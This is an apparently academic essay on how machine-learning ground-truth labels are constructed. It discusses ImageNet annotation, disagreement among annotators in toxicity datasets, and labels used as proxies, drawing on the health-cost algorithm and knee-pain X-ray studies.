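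A widely used mushroom dataset shows how later users can lose information the experts had. Its labels come from the Audubon Society's field guide to North American mushrooms, which describes some species as edible, some as poisonous and some as of unknown edibility. The dataset combines the last two groups into a single "poisonous" class and doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, since a mushroom wrongly labelled edible could kill, while one wrongly labelled poisonous only means a missed meal. But it doesn't suit a chemist who wants to know which features go with toxins, because some of the "poisonous" mushrooms may be harmless. A model that correctly recognised one of these as harmless would be marked wrong. Högberg and colleagues note that nobody knows how many published results would have been different with all three classes.

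The makers of synthetic data know the right answers because they put them there. In one study, researchers inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to compare how well neural networks and people could find them. The locations of these nodules are certain, but someone had to decide what a nodule looks like, and a network that finds all the artificial ones may still miss real ones that look different.

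Offenhuber argues that the quality of synthetic data depends on what people use it for rather than how closely it matches the world. If a vision model fails to recognise people in hats, for example, its builders can paint hats onto the training images. If they have too few scans of a rare brain tumour, they can generate more. But to check whether the model recognises real tumours, they still need some correct labels for real scans.

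### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is the best-known ground truth made by a crowd. Its makers wanted to illustrate most English nouns with photographs, and they took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges concepts in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual competition that began in 2010 and used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. Each photograph had exactly one correct label.

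Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that each ImageNet photograph had a proposed label before any annotator saw it. The dataset's makers searched for the names of a category, such as "whippet", in several search engines and several languages, and every image returned got "whippet" as its proposed label. Workers then saw a grid of these images and a description of the category with links to Wikipedia. They selected every image that contained a whippet and were told to ignore anything else in the picture. An image stayed in the dataset if a large enough majority selected it. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were.

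According to Högberg and colleagues, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Adding up their votes makes sense if they all understood a category the same way and could recognise it from a short description, and if the majority was usually right. These assumptions are fairly safe for bananas but less so for the 24 breeds of terrier in ImageNet, which few people can tell apart. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, most workers would probably have accepted it.

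The assumptions are weakest for categories of people. The full ImageNet, from which the competition categories came, had 2,832 of them, including "debtor" and "snob", and a photograph can't show whether someone is in debt. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that the companies and researchers who commission labels also write the instructions, and that annotators, most of whom live in poorer countries, rarely have a chance to challenge them. If so, high agreement may show only that the annotators followed the same instructions.

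Tsipras and colleagues measured some of the consequences in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the guesses of ten models to draw up a short list of plausible labels for each photograph, then asked new workers to pick a label for every object and say which object was the main one. The workers found objects from more than one category in 2,156 photographs. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. For example, a photograph labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, might show a military uniform more prominently. These 650 photographs are 6.5% of the sample, so switching their labels to the workers' choice could change a model's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points.

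On these photographs, models still gave ImageNet's label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a quirk of the dataset. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube, so when a photograph shows both, "pickelhaube" is the more likely label. Relying on this pattern works on ImageNet because of how its makers searched for pictures, and there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

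### How a convention hardens

The organisers of the ImageNet competition fixed a set of categories and images while the rest of the dataset kept growing. They did this because researchers can compare results only if they all use the same test. By 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues were calling the competition the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition.

Researchers competing on a leaderboard have an incentive to fit their models to the dataset's quirks. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) cites a 2020 finding by Beyer and colleagues that many reported gains in accuracy came from peculiarities of the dataset, not from better methods.

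Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, studied teams of experts who label data and found that some work from principles, some revise their labels in rounds and some improvise. Most people who use a benchmark had no part in making it, and they can't tell from the labels alone which of these methods was used.

Högberg and colleagues give several examples of what can go wrong. Undocumented processing made the task artificially easy in some public MRI datasets, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had little capacity. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only the smaller size, so anyone using one today has to shrink their images too. The UCI Adult income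 data, which became a standard benchmark, was collected to demonstrate a data-visualisation tool.

Even when the makers correct a dataset, many users keep the old one. Luccioni and Crawford count five official versions of ImageNet and at least four unofficial ones, and a popular leaderboard mixed results from several of them. In 2021, after critics objected to offensive categories, ImageNet's makers released a version of the full dataset that kept only 158 of the categories of people. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a widely used software library, including 20 that dated from after this release. Only one of the 65 used the new version, while 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's official website no longer offered.

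Researchers may also keep using a benchmark because they have no working alternative. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studies a consortium that established a benchmark for predicting neoantigens, the altered protein fragments on tumour cells that some personalised cancer treatments target. Högberg and colleagues report that the benchmark's accuracy was somewhat contested, but that researchers went on using it because no other benchmark for the task worked.

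### Labels that record plain facts

One objection to this view is that many labels simply record facts. Russakovsky and colleagues checked ImageNet's labels and found them 99.7% precise, meaning that nearly every photograph contained the object named in its label. Jaton concedes that people who label faces and cars have little to disagree about. Even in the saliency project, one researcher thought that outlines would cause few arguments, because "you know where the tree ends".

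Högberg and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that anyone who considers all the steps in making a ground truth will see that other choices would have led to a different one. This is true, but it shows only that people choose which facts to record. In ImageNet, for example, the 99.7% is compatible with the 650 photographs on which most workers chose another main object, because a photograph of a soldier can contain a pickelhaube even if nobody would mention it first. The label is true, but treating it as the only correct answer was questionable.

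Högberg and colleagues also reply that experts are not neutral sensors, since doctors who read the same scan often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. They are right, but fallible experts can still be trying to establish a fact. If two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, at least one of them is wrong, and a biopsy may show which. But if two annotators disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the disagreement may be human label variation, with neither of them mistaken. Smart and colleagues write that ground truth in computer science doesn't exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. That is a fair description of a set of labels, but whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

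### Constructed but correct

People who hold that every ground truth is constructed mostly agree that this does not make any of them wrong. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, argues that the biases in a ground truth are not bad in themselves, because they define what a model is supposed to learn and make it possible to measure whether the model has learned it. Högberg and colleagues think that a ground truth made deliberately for one context will be sharper and more useful, though it will suit fewer places.

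This answers the objection, but it also means that calling a ground truth "constructed" is no criticism of it, since good ones are constructed too. Holders of the view sometimes forget this. Jaton, for example, calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary" in Issues in Science and Technology. They are limited, but a choice isn't arbitrary merely because somebody could have chosen differently. Whoever labelled the unknown mushrooms as poisonous had a good reason, because eating them could be dangerous.

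### Whether the view predicts any failures

The objection that the view fits any result, which Högberg and colleagues do not discuss, is harder to answer. A defender of the view can explain a model's failure in a new hospital by saying that the setting was different, and its success by saying that the setting was similar enough. Knowing that people had labelled the lymph-node slides in WILDS, for instance, would not have helped anyone predict the drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which probably came from a difference in staining.

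The best answer comes from Tsipras and colleagues. They worked out what errors should result from the choice to show workers a single proposed label at a time, then looked for those errors and found them. Models were about ten points less accurate on photographs with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when a model got credit for naming any of the objects. So the models' apparent weakness on these photographs was mostly due to the scoring.

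But Tsipras and colleagues are not constructionists. They write of an "underlying ground truth" that benchmarks fail to capture fully, the kind of language Högberg and colleagues want researchers to give up. They also found that people agreed more often with models that scored higher on ImageNet, so progress on the benchmark was at least partly real. One can trace failures to how people made the labels without accepting constructionism.

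The constructionists' case studies do contain predictions. Jaton's account implies that a model should do best on the ground truth its builders worked with and lose its lead on others, which the saliency researchers could have checked quickly. Kang expects voice-based predictions of employee fit to be unreliable, and an employer could test this by following up on the people it hired. More generally, Högberg and colleagues recommend making several ground truths for the same task and comparing models on each. When the inputs and categories stay the same, this would also reveal δ, the share of labels that depends on the disputed choices.

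## The view that disagreement among annotators belongs in the label

Pluralists about labels think that when two groups of people label the same comments differently, both are often right, and that a dataset should record both answers. Plank (2022) gave the view its main term, human label variation, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Such variation can arise because a text is ambiguous, annotators are unsure or sincerely disagree, or several answers are correct. It differs from error, such as a lapse of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different views can't all hold.

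Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense where people largely agree, for example on whether a photograph contains a bird. It makes less sense when annotators must judge whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?".

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call this approach perspectivism and distinguish two versions. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions but still reduce them to one label. Strong perspectivists keep every opinion through training and testing. Basile and colleagues think that even medicine needs one version or the other. For instance, pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a slide that is hard to read may still have one right answer,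 so weak perspectivism seems enough here. Strong perspectivism is easier to justify for toxicity and hate speech.

### How a majority vote removes a minority

Suppose that ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, label 1,000 comments. On 200 of them, everyone in A says the comment is harmless and everyone in B says it is toxic. The groups agree on the rest. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, as many do, its labels match A's opinion on all 1,000 comments and B's on 800. A model that reproduces every label scores 100%, although people in B would say that it is wrong on one comment in five.

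Hiring more annotators makes this worse. If a researcher draws five people at random from a large population with the same 70:30 mix, B will have the majority about 16% of the time. With 25 people, that falls to about 2%, and the label becomes more stable only because B is almost always outvoted.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains that majority voting assumes annotators are equally reliable and make mistakes at random. If five annotators each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time. When the majority is right, the outvoted annotators are mistaken, and nothing is lost by ignoring them. But a vote of seven to three doesn't show whether the three were careless or saw something the others missed.

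*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely individual annotators agree with the majority label. In GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset labelled by 82 raters in India, 27 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a comment expressed disgust. In a second dataset, about 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive also had a kappa below 0.3. These are too many people to dismiss as a few bad workers, but the figures alone don't show whether they held a different view or paid little attention.

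Researchers often can't check this, because they don't know who the annotators were. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) complains that crowdwork platforms treat workers as interchangeable, although experience can be a kind of expertise. For example, among people who have suffered abuse online, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. The paper adds that workers often try to guess what the person paying them wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, found the same pressure. It also found that annotators increasingly check labels that a model has proposed, and tend to accept any that look plausible. In either case, annotators' labels may agree more than their judgments do.

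### The same comments, different annotators

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country judged each post, and their majority vote became that country's label. Annotators in Britain and Australia, for instance, labelled a complaint about Malays being "holier than thou" as hate, while those in Singapore did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the country's majority vote may have overruled any Malay annotators.

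The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues also compared random groups of five annotators drawn from all the countries, and those groups agreed about 81% of the time. So most of the disagreement between countries would arise between any two small groups. Nationality adds about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for the pair that agreed least. Some of this may reflect recruitment, since the Singaporean annotators came from a different platform.

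A model's score depended on which country's labels Lee and colleagues used. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Lower agreement among the Singaporean annotators doesn't seem to be the main reason, since GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed. Asking the model whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not help. Current models are much more capable and might respond better to such a prompt.

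Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared groups within the United States. They had three pools of annotators rate 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, the collection behind the WILDS toxicity data. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool belonged to neither group. Each comment got five ratings from each pool.

For about 12% of comments, the average rating in the African American pool differed from that in the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, and with only one control pool there is no way to tell how many. But the examples are hard to explain by chance alone. Four of the five control annotators rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ annotators did.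 All the LGBTQ annotators, but none of the control annotators, rated as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on existing benchmarks. The scores below give the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one:

| Pool that labelled the training data | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
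|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American | 0.709 | 0.914 |

Of the three classifiers, the one trained on LGBTQ annotators' ratings performed best on HateCheck, a hate-speech test set, and worst on Civil Comments. The one trained on African American annotators' ratings did the reverse. The people who label a benchmark therefore help determine which annotators' training labels appear best.

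Politics and beliefs can matter more than race or nationality. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Some posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs on a standard questionnaire, the less racist they found these posts (r = −0.57). Conservatives also found them less racist than liberals did (r = −0.44). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives were more likely to call posts in African American English racist.

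Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and neither correlation is strong.

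### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to store the share of annotators who chose each answer. For the ten annotators above, the shares are p = (0.7, 0.3). A model predicts its own shares q, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

which is lowest when q = p. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, p becomes (1, 0), and training pushes the model towards certainty about a comment that divided the annotators.

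Researchers can score the predictions in a similar way, by adding up the differences |pₖ − qₖ|. A model that predicts (0.7, 0.3) gets a perfect 0, and one that assigns a probability of 1 to the comment being harmless gets 0.6. Both are equally accurate when scored against the majority label.

Ratings on a scale need more care because averaging them can hide disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. In one of its datasets, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, would label the questions as slightly similar, a judgement none of the four made. The organisers instead measure how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to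 match the real ones.

Even a full set of shares doesn't record which annotator chose which label. Two comments can both split seven to three with different people in the minority, so some researchers train models to predict each annotator's answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement and traces how these models developed. Early ones had a separate output layer for every annotator, which is impractical when thousands of people label a few items each. Later ones learn a short list of numbers describing each annotator and combine it with the text. Xu and Jurgens consider partial pooling the most expressive approach. It treats a new annotator as similar to the others until there are enough labels to show otherwise.

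A developer who can predict individual answers can also choose a panel and score a comment by how that panel would vote. Xu and Jurgens describe a system of this kind called jury learning. If group g has a share w_g of the seats, the predicted share of votes for "toxic" is

Σ_g w_g P(toxic | x, g).

For the comment that divided groups A and B, this is 0.3 if the panel mirrors the population and 0.5 if the groups have equal seats. If B has 60% of the seats, it is 0.6 and the comment counts as toxic. Somebody still has to choose the panel, but the choice is visible.

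All these methods need more annotators per item than most datasets have. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 for a yes-or-no label. In one survey of experiments where people judged models' output, 57% collected three judgements per item. If 30% of a population finds a comment toxic, an estimate from three randomly chosen people has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and one from 12 people still has a standard error of 13.

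Recent evidence for these methods is encouraging but thin. Fifteen teams entered the 2025 competition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Two teams gave a language model an annotator's earlier answers, used it to predict that person's next one, and combined these predictions to estimate the share of annotators choosing each label. Another team gave its model annotators' personal details and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. But beating the organisers' baselines is weak evidence that a method works, because they were deliberately simple. One guessed at random and the other always gave the most common answer.

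Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, applies the idea to pictures. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults to predict which groups would view a new image more favourably, then ran it on photographs from an earlier study of protests. Photographs that the study's annotators had scored as more violent also had higher predicted favourability among Republicans and conservatives. If those predictions are right, a researcher who uses the violence scores to explain how people react to protests may partly be measuring the audience's politics.

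Sirotkina also cites studies in which models trained on annotators' separate opinions matched the distribution of human answers as well as majority-trained models did, or better. The result is real, but one would expect these models to do well on that test. Plank, by contrast, complained in 2022 that most researchers who proposed such methods still tested them against majority labels. No score is neutral between the two approaches, because choosing a score means deciding whether the model should predict the majority answer or the full distribution of answers.

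### How much of the disagreement is carelessness

Some apparent differences of opinion come from people who clicked without reading. One way to find out how many is to repeat the labelling, as Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) did in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* They started from a study by Northcutt and colleagues, who had used an algorithm to find items in well-known test sets whose labels looked wrong. Five crowdworkers had then checked each item, and the original label stood if at least three of them chose it alone. Wong and colleagues put the suspect items from nine test sets to new crowdworkers and compared the old majority votes with the new ones, using

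reliability = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the Amazon reviews, the two majorities agreed on 64.8% of items, compared with the 62.0% expected by chance. The reliability is therefore 1 − 0.352/0.380, or about 0.07. Newsgroup posts and IMDB film reviews had almost the same reliability, and none of the three figures differed significantly from zero. The six sets of images had higher reliability, from 0.38 to 0.58, but all fell below 0.6, a common minimum.

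The result shows that five crowdworkers could not settle which of the suspect text labels needed correcting. It doesn't mean that the three test sets have random labels, because Wong and colleagues stress that the suspect items are unusually hard and do not represent the full benchmarks.

Wong and colleagues ran a follow-up whose results are hard for pluralists to explain. They hired more experienced workers for a small sample from each set, again with two separate votes of five. Reliability rose for all nine sets, and for the Amazon reviews it rose from 0.07 to 0.64. If the first workers had disagreed because the reviews support several readings, the experienced ones should have disagreed too. A pluralist could reply that experienced workers agree because they are alike, which might explain agreement about insults but is a strained explanation for agreement about product reviews.

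Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would disagree with each other about as often, so a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence that annotators hold different views.

Pluralists can reply that carelessness is a reason to collect better data, and that a majority vote hides carelessness as thoroughly as it hides minority opinions. There are also ways to tell carelessness from real disagreement, such as Lee and colleagues' comparison with random groups, or asking annotators for their reasons. For one of the competition datasets, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each label, and then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. If the other annotators accept the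 explanation for a label they didn't choose, that label is probably not a slip. This method works but is slow, and Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

### What a person's group predicts

Many arguments for pluralism are about groups, but group membership is often a poor predictor of how a particular person will label. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the odds that a control annotator would rate a comment as toxic were 0.96 times those for an LGBTQ annotator, and the control and African American pools did not differ significantly. Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference.

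Prabhakaran and colleagues found a difference by race in how well annotators of the sentiment data agreed with the majority label. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, while gender and politics made no significant difference. But kappa varied much more within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen white annotator will agree with the majority label more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does only about 55% of the time.

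A model that predicts how "Black annotators" will label a comment may therefore be wrong about many of them. Xu and Jurgens warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from their group, and cite work in which adding demographic details to a model brought limited gains. The team that found nationality and ethnicity useful in the 2025 competition also warned against relying on them.

The best reply is that pluralism doesn't depend on demographic groups. Researchers can predict a person's labels from that person's earlier labels, or ask about relevant attitudes. In Sap and colleagues' first study, people's beliefs about racism predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts far better than their race did.

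Groups may still matter for particular comments, even if they make little difference on average. Goyal and colleagues found that identities were mentioned in 71% of the comments on which their annotator pools differed most, and in about half of those on which the pools' averages were equal. They recommend recruiting annotators from a group to check comments that refer to it, which is cheaper than having every group label everything.

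### When a system has to decide

Critics of this view argue that somebody has to turn the annotators' opinions into one answer eventually, so a dataset might as well do it at the start. A content moderator, for example, has to decide whether to remove a comment even when annotators disagree about it.

But a good decision may need more than the majority's answer. Suppose that a share p of readers find a comment toxic. Leaving it up costs each of them a, and removing it costs each other reader b. Removal does less harm overall when pa > (1 − p)b, or

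p > b / (a + b).

If reading abuse is as bad as missing a harmless comment, the threshold is 50%, the same as in a majority vote. If reading abuse is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the platform should remove a comment that three annotators in ten call abusive. A platform that stored only the majority label can't apply this rule or change the threshold later.

Denton and colleagues describe a case where the critics have a stronger point. When a dataset is supposed to record whether comments break a platform's rules, its makers may not want annotators to rely on their own experience. An annotator who sincerely dislikes a rule and ignores it has then made a mistake. How much disagreement counts as error depends on how clear the rules are. Lee and colleagues gave all their annotators the same definition of hate speech, with examples, and the labels still differed by country.

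Pluralists also have to say whose disagreement counts. Goyal and colleagues would give more weight to the people a comment targets, which is reasonable for abuse. But a dataset that records everyone's opinion of an anti-Black post includes the opinions of people who endorse racist beliefs, and these lower the share who call the post racist. Xu and Jurgens observe that researchers in this field mostly describe how well their models serve different groups, without saying how well they should. A platform that doesn't want racists' opinions to help decide what is labeled racist has to exclude them deliberately, and it needs a moral argument for doing so.

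## The view that labels are proxies to be tested against outcomes

Researchers who treat labels as measurements care most about how well a label tracks the thing it stands for. If every clerk in a hospital records the same cost for a patient's treatment, the figure is probably right, but cost may still be a poor guide to how ill the patient is. These researchers think they can at least partly settle how good a guide a label is by comparing it with something that should correlate with it, such as a blood test or the patient's later health.

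Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out this view for computer scientists, drawing on psychology, education and political science. They discuss constructs such as socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income as a proxy for it, but an artist with a fortune and a small income would then score too low. They argue that many unfair results come from confusing the proxy with the construct and so treating the proxy as ground truth.

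### Reliability and validity

Even a simple measurement contains error. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height h as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. With a ruler, errors are about as likely to be too high as too low, so the average of many measurements approaches h. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would leave the exaggeration in place and make the difference between men and women look larger than it is. In the same way, hiring more annotators removes their random slips but not a mistake they all share.

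*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that judge other models' output, and links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whose rating, from a statistical model based on pupils' test scores, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the ratings were unreliable.

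Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity, or how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure, as a matter of degree. They describe seven kinds of evidence for it, and three are especially useful for medical labels. A measure has content validity if it covers the important parts of the construct and nothing else. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and predictive validity if it predicts related things that are not part of the measure.

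Predictive validity depends on how well a label, or a model's output, predicts something other than the label. It is easy to confuse with a good test-set score, which measures only how well the model predicts the label.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with other tools based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as reoffending.

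Evaluations of AI systems can have the same weakness. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI have paid little attention to construct validity. It cites work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents don't support the productivity claims people base on them. For example, an agent might complete most of a benchmark's tasks and still save an office no time if the staff have to check everything it does.

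### Health-care cost as a label for need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They choose these patients partly with commercial software, and the industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Its developers wanted to predict need, but they used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the training label. The inputs came from insurance claims and did not include race.

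Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital, along with the patients' costs and medical records. The software treated the two groups alike when judged by its own label, cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The results were very different when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Writing R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of chronic conditions, the pattern is

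E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Software that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

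To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of patients above the threshold who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's group, so it would score higher on a benchmark based on cost. The Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used programs, including this one.

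A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in blood pressure and in blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the same risk score, Black patients were less healthy than white patients on all of these measures. A missed diagnosis and a faulty blood test would have different causes, so a single error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

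### Predicting pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Doctors often judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint gradually deteriorates, by grading an X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The grade reflects signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in white British populations and published it in 1957.

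In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't capture. The cause matters for treatment because surgery can treat knee damage but not stress.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study in which Pierson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. The pain score came from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the leg, and ran from 0 (worst) to 100. They developed the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others, 16% of whom were Black.

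They then fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity,

where "group" records whether the patient is Black. The coefficient b is the difference in pain that remains between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad. They fitted it once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, and did the same for income and education. The table gives the remaining gaps in points on the pain scale:

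| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's measure accounted for 43%. The same X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade left out, and much of it concerned Black patients. Most of the gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee could account for much of it.

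### Why agreement with radiologists hid the problem

The usual way to build a program for reading knee X-rays is to train it on radiologists' grades and test it against more of them. As a check on their methods, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict these grades. It accounted for 87% of the variation in them (R² = 0.87), which was comparable to earlier models designed for the task.

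The grades account for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, so even a model that matched every grade would account for only that much.

The network trained on pain would have scored poorly on a benchmark of radiologists' grades. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels, with as many knees in each as in the corresponding grade, the levels matched the radiologists' grades only 49% of the time. But the levels predicted pain better than the grades did, with an R² of 0.15 against 0.10. A low match with radiologists could also mean that a model is bad, so the comparison with pain was needed to show that this one wasn't.

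The network used information in the images beyond the signs that radiologists already record. The grade and 18 other recorded features together explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, and adjusting for them did not weaken the link between those predictions and pain. Nobody knows what explains the rest of the variation. The researchers could map which areas of an image affected the predictions, and these were in plausible parts of the joint, but they could not identify the features involved.

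### Training without Black patients

The researchers also tested how much the result depended on who was in the training data. They trained one network on data with all the Black patients removed, and five others on datasets of the same size, made by removing randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while the five trained on diverse data averaged 4.9 times as much.

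The grade accounts for 9% of the gap, so these figures correspond to roughly 20% and 44% of it. Changing the label helped even without any Black patients in the training data, and including them about doubled the benefit. Including them without changing the label would have helped little, because the network would have learned to reproduce the grade for everyone.

### Whether the cause is in the knee

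Grote and Keeling object that the researchers attribute the extra pain to the knee without giving a causal explanation. The objection has force, because reported pain has many causes. To see how other causes could affect the network, divide the pain score into a part K that comes from the knee and a part S that comes from everything else. A network trained to predict pain from an X-ray x learns

E[pain | x] = E[K | x] + E[S | x].

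If the X-ray contains no information about S, the last term is the same for every patient, and differences in the network's predictions reflect only the knee. The strength of this design is that stress can affect what patients report without affecting what the network learns about their knees. But if an X-ray reveals something about a patient's weight, work or race, the network can also use that to predict S.

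The researchers checked whether the network was relying on clues to a patient's social group. Before adjustment, a one-point difference in its prediction was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. After they adjusted for race, income and education, the figure was 0.83. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group they examined. Its predictions therefore almost certainly reflected something beyond social group, though these checks can't rule out that some of the 43% came from clues to that group.

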